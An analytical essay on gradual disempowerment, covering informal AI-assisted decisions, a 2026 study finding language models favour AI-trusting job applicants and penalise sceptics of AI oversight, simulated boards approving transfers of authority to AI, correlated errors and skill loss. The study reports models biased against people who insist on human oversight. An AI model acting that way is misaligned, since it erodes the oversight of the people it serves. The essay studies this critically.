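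A rising share of decisions effectively made by AI would be evidence for only part of the third step. A manager who follows ChatGPT's advice still pays tax, votes and can resign in protest, so the employer and the state still need that manager for almost everything except judgement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. But if companies compiled that figure from their official procedures, it would miss every decision that AI mainly made but a person signed.

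### What informal use adds

An insurer that wants software to settle claims has to buy it, test it and usually get a senior person to approve it, and someone can object at each stage. When claims staff start asking a chatbot what to pay, nobody has to approve it. Boudreaux told RAND that millions of reasonable choices to delegate can add up to a situation in which "no human is really deciding anything".

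The person who signs a decision also stays responsible for it. That seems right, but it can lead an employer to blame the person and overlook the assistant's influence. If a council disciplines a housing officer for wrongly refusing a family on an assistant's recommendation, the officer's replacement may ask the same assistant and refuse the next family.

Safety tests may miss the problem too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes able to act through its user as fast as the user stops second-guessing it. That speed depends partly on the system's own answers. A developer could therefore establish before launch that no single answer does much harm, but a user who has had a hundred good answers about tax may not check the next one.

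Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. Suppose one grant officer takes a week to read every application, while another pastes them into an assistant and finishes in a morning. If their manager values speed, the first officer will have to work the same way. The funder's money would then go to the applications the assistant recommends, even though both officers kept their jobs. Employment figures would not show this stage, but the AI decision share would rise.

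This is a loss of control only if the assistant's choices differ from what the officers would want on reflection. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes hand over value-laden work. Their argument is plausible but untested, because they did not compare what human-AI teams produce with what people produce alone.

### Does AI promote people who trust AI?

AI could also influence who makes decisions. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a possible feedback loop in which AI models favour job applicants who trust AI, and those applicants end up in charge and hand more decisions to AI.

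For the hiring half, Mao and colleagues took 566 real CVs from 24 occupations and had GPT-4o rewrite only the self-introduction, in four versions. One expressed trust in AI, a sceptical one stressed checking AI's work and keeping people in charge, a neutral one mentioned AI as a useful tool, and one didn't mention AI. Seven models then chose between versions of the same CV, so the qualifications were identical. In a second test, the models chose between different people in the same occupation.

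The table shows how far the trusting version led the sceptical one, measured as wins minus losses per 100 comparisons.

| Model | Same CV | Different candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 19 |

The models penalised scepticism more consistently than they rewarded trust. Two of the seven ranked the neutral version above the trusting one, but all seven ranked the sceptical version last. The pattern in GPT-4o's choices held even for chefs and fitness staff. Telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes to AI cut the trusting version's lead over the sceptical one only from 81 to 59.

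In the second half, GPT-4o played five-member boards whose members all shared one attitude. They voted on proposals that were either sound or contained a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations or figures that didn't add up. Every type of board approved at least 97% of the sound proposals. Trusting boards also approved 86.5% of the flawed ones, compared with 77.0% for neutral boards, 51.4% for boards that never mentioned AI and 14.9% for sceptical boards. Trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to transfer executive authority to AI agents.

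The board results are close to circular because GPT-4o, which played the board members, was partly following instructions. The prompt for trusting members described human judgement as "often inconsistent, slow, or biased", and the prompt for sceptical members called human oversight non-negotiable. GPT-4o also wrote the proposals, checked them and advised the boards. Mao and colleagues involved no human directors and acknowledge that real boards are more varied.

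The hiring half has stronger support, but the effect nearly disappears when the candidates differ in other ways. The 6-point lead that GPT-4o gives trusting candidates means that one beats a sceptical candidate about 53 times in 100. Suppose a company's recruits start out half trusting and half sceptical, then go through five rounds of selection that each favour trusting candidates by that much. About 64% of those who reach the board would be trusting, and a board of five would have a trusting majority about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if selection favoured neither group.

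That assumes GPT-4o decides every selection. If it decided one in ten and the rest were neutral, only about 51% of those who reach the board would be trusting. So the loop is weak while AI decides only a small share of hires, and would strengthen as that share grew.

### Why delegating may leave people in control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. A minister may sign hundreds of letters a month that civil servants wrote, but is still in control if they set the policy, can ask to see the file and can withdraw a letter that turns out to be wrong. On this view, a high AI decision share is no more alarming than the share of decisions that staff already make for their bosses.

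In some ways, an AI assistant may be safer to delegate to than a civil servant, because it has no career or budget to protect and no pet projects to promote. It can also give people control they never had. For example, a small-town councillor who can't afford a lawyer can now ask it what a contract's termination clause means before voting on the contract.

Relying on AI isn't necessarily harmful, even when people lose skills. Sharma and colleagues give the example of GPS, which has left most people unable to navigate by the stars but no less able to get where they want to go. They consider deferring to someone disempowering only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't match their values.

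People who follow better advice also get more of what they want, and AI advice has become very good in at least one field, forecasting. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the separate spring round, but 20 points a year before that. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark. A shop owner who ignores a good forecast of next month's sales will end up with the wrong stock and gain no control by doing so.

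The comparison with staff is weaker in other respects. A minister's officials know local facts that nobody typed into a prompt, and they can refuse, leak or resign. They also disagree with one another, whereas thousands of offices may consult the same model. People can eventually check forecasts against events and learn how far to trust a forecaster. But nobody scores the decision to make one employee redundant instead of another, and no forecast can settle whether the company should value loyalty or output.

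### Critics of the thesis, and the replies

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of the thesis either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims people don't share, or leave a few people in power rather than no one.

Davidson expects wages to disappear but people to keep an income, because they would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI earned. AI might make most films and news, but people with money would still choose what to watch. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, then agree to prevent it. Davidson, who describes his piece as rough notes, guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from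 misaligned AI.

Defenders of the thesis reply that AI could obey its instructions and still serve an institution better than it serves the people nominally in charge. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argued in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Defenders also point to the British monarchy, since officials do a great deal in the King's name that he does not decide. Critics answer that kings did not lose their powers peacefully. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and later monarchs gave up power knowing this had happened.

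Another reply is that shares and pensions are worth something only while a state enforces property rights, so people who live entirely on them depend heavily on a government that no longer needs their work. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, keeping their wealth and status for now but losing control later.

The humanities grants case fits Davidson's version better than Kulveit's, because power moved from the agency's acting chairman to two staffers who used ChatGPT. Informal use may often shift power this way, because a general assistant answers whoever is typing, and that person may not share the employer's aims.

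*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios like Kulveit's include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. It argues that people notice what is happening, organise and fight back, and it expects the fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Known cases partly support this argument. MPs investigated the football ban, grant holders sued, and Kingsland's council rescinded its ordinance.

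But in all three cases, the public learned what AI had contributed only through an inquiry, a court order or a records request. Informal use therefore weakens the main defence that Jedlička describes. It also weakens Davidson's argument that society can deal with gradual problems as they appear, because people have to notice a change before they can respond to it.

### Do people still overrule AI when it is wrong?

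If people set goals and check results, they should catch bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants caught some of it, and caught more when they had rewards and feedback. Nobody has repeated such a test over several years on the same kind of work, so we don't know whether the share people catch is changing. Figures on how many people use AI, for how many hours, or in how much of their text don't measure this.

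Decisions can improve even as people get worse at catching an AI's errors, so good results are not enough to show that humans remain in control. Suppose an assistant gives officers wrong advice in 10% of cases and they catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of decisions go wrong. Later the assistant errs in only 2% of cases, but the officers have relaxed and catch just 20% of the errors, so 1.6% of decisions go wrong. If a faulty update then pushed the assistant's error rate back to 10% and officers still caught only 20% of the errors, 8% of decisions would go wrong, twice as many as at the start.

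### Could people decide without it?

ChatGPT outages provide a little evidence of how much people depend on it. Share trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by only about 6% during outages in 2023, so most trading did not depend on ChatGPT at the time. But those investors had learned to trade before it existed, and that kind of experience could become rarer as staff turn over. If 15% of an office's staff leave each year and every recruit uses an assistant from the first day, more than half of the staff will never have done the job without one after five years, and four in five after ten.

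Economic theory suggests that the damage could spread beyond one office. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. When people work out their own cases, they also add a little to the general knowledge. For example, a doctor who puzzles over a strange rash may learn something that helps other doctors.

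In the model, AI that gives good advice on particular cases leaves people with less reason to learn, so they add less to shared knowledge. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. Shared knowledge needs constant upkeep, so there can also be a critical level below which people no longer learn enough to sustain it.

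In the model, the community ends up worse off even though each person is right to follow AI's advice, which suggests that good advice alone is not enough reason for everyone to follow it. However, the result depends on how readily people stop learning when advice improves, and nobody has measured that for managers or officials. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly claims that institutions weaken their own capacity for judgement each time they bypass people. It proposes this mechanism for a speculative future, so the claim is a hypothesis to test, not evidence that the process has begun.

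### Do many decisions go wrong together?

Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment is especially likely if different systems go wrong in correlated ways. Suppose, for example, that ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a strong applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is about one in ten million. If all ten follow the same model's output, it is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer would notice the difference by checking its own record.

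Real use falls between uniform and independent advice. Managers describe applicants differently, models give varying answers, and assistants tend to agree with what the user already thinks, all of which should make their advice less uniform. But some evidence suggests that AI advice is still correlated. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores for conference papers agreed much more with each other than with human reviewers' scores. Share prices also moved together more when ChatGPT was working than when it was down.

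A chatbot's market share doesn't answer the question, because millions of people can use one model for unrelated things. Better evidence would come from giving the same case to many managers, some with an assistant and some without, and comparing how often each group makes the same mistake. (Shared errors do have one advantage. A company can correct a model once for everyone, while ten thousand managers with ten thousand different prejudices are much harder to correct. The same access would let the company push all those decisions in a direction of its choosing.)

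### Could people take the decisions back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Nothing so far comes close to meeting that standard. Courts and councils have undone individual decisions, and about a fifth of federal judges ban AI from their chambers entirely.

It may be harder for a whole industry to turn back. An insurer that told its staff to stop using assistants would work more slowly than rivals that kept them, and its managers could keep using them on their own phones. This kind of competition is central to Kulveit's argument. Half of the chief executives in Charter's survey feared for their jobs if they got their AI strategy wrong this year, which hints at such pressure. Fear of falling behind explains why companies adopt AI, but it doesn't show that they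 couldn't stop.

Moon and Boudreaux treat their end state, in which one minimal coalition decides everything, as the point of irreversibility. This state is a useful warning sign, but a poor test of irreversibility on its own. A dictatorship meets the definition, even if the dictator is human. So does a committee that requires unanimity, because only the whole committee can decide anything, even though every member has a veto. Analysts therefore also need Moon and Boudreaux's other measures, of the coalition's size and membership.

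The end state is not necessarily permanent, since a panel that copies an assistant can go back to reading the files. But an office could still have dozens of possible human majorities on paper after everyone who could do the work unaided had retired. Whether people can recover control depends on the skills, institutions and political standing they have left, and the coalition structure doesn't measure any of these.

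Moon and Boudreaux propose a minimum human presence in fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. For decisions that people sign, this minimum would have to count only people who reach their own view. At least four members of a five-person panel would have to decide unaided to limit an assistant's influence to that of one ordinary vote.

That would lose much of the time AI saves, and it would lead to more mistakes where the assistant is more accurate than the panel. A council might accept this when deciding whether to take a child into care, but not when issuing parking permits. The council would also need a way to check compliance, such as having each member record a view and a reason before anyone opens the assistant.
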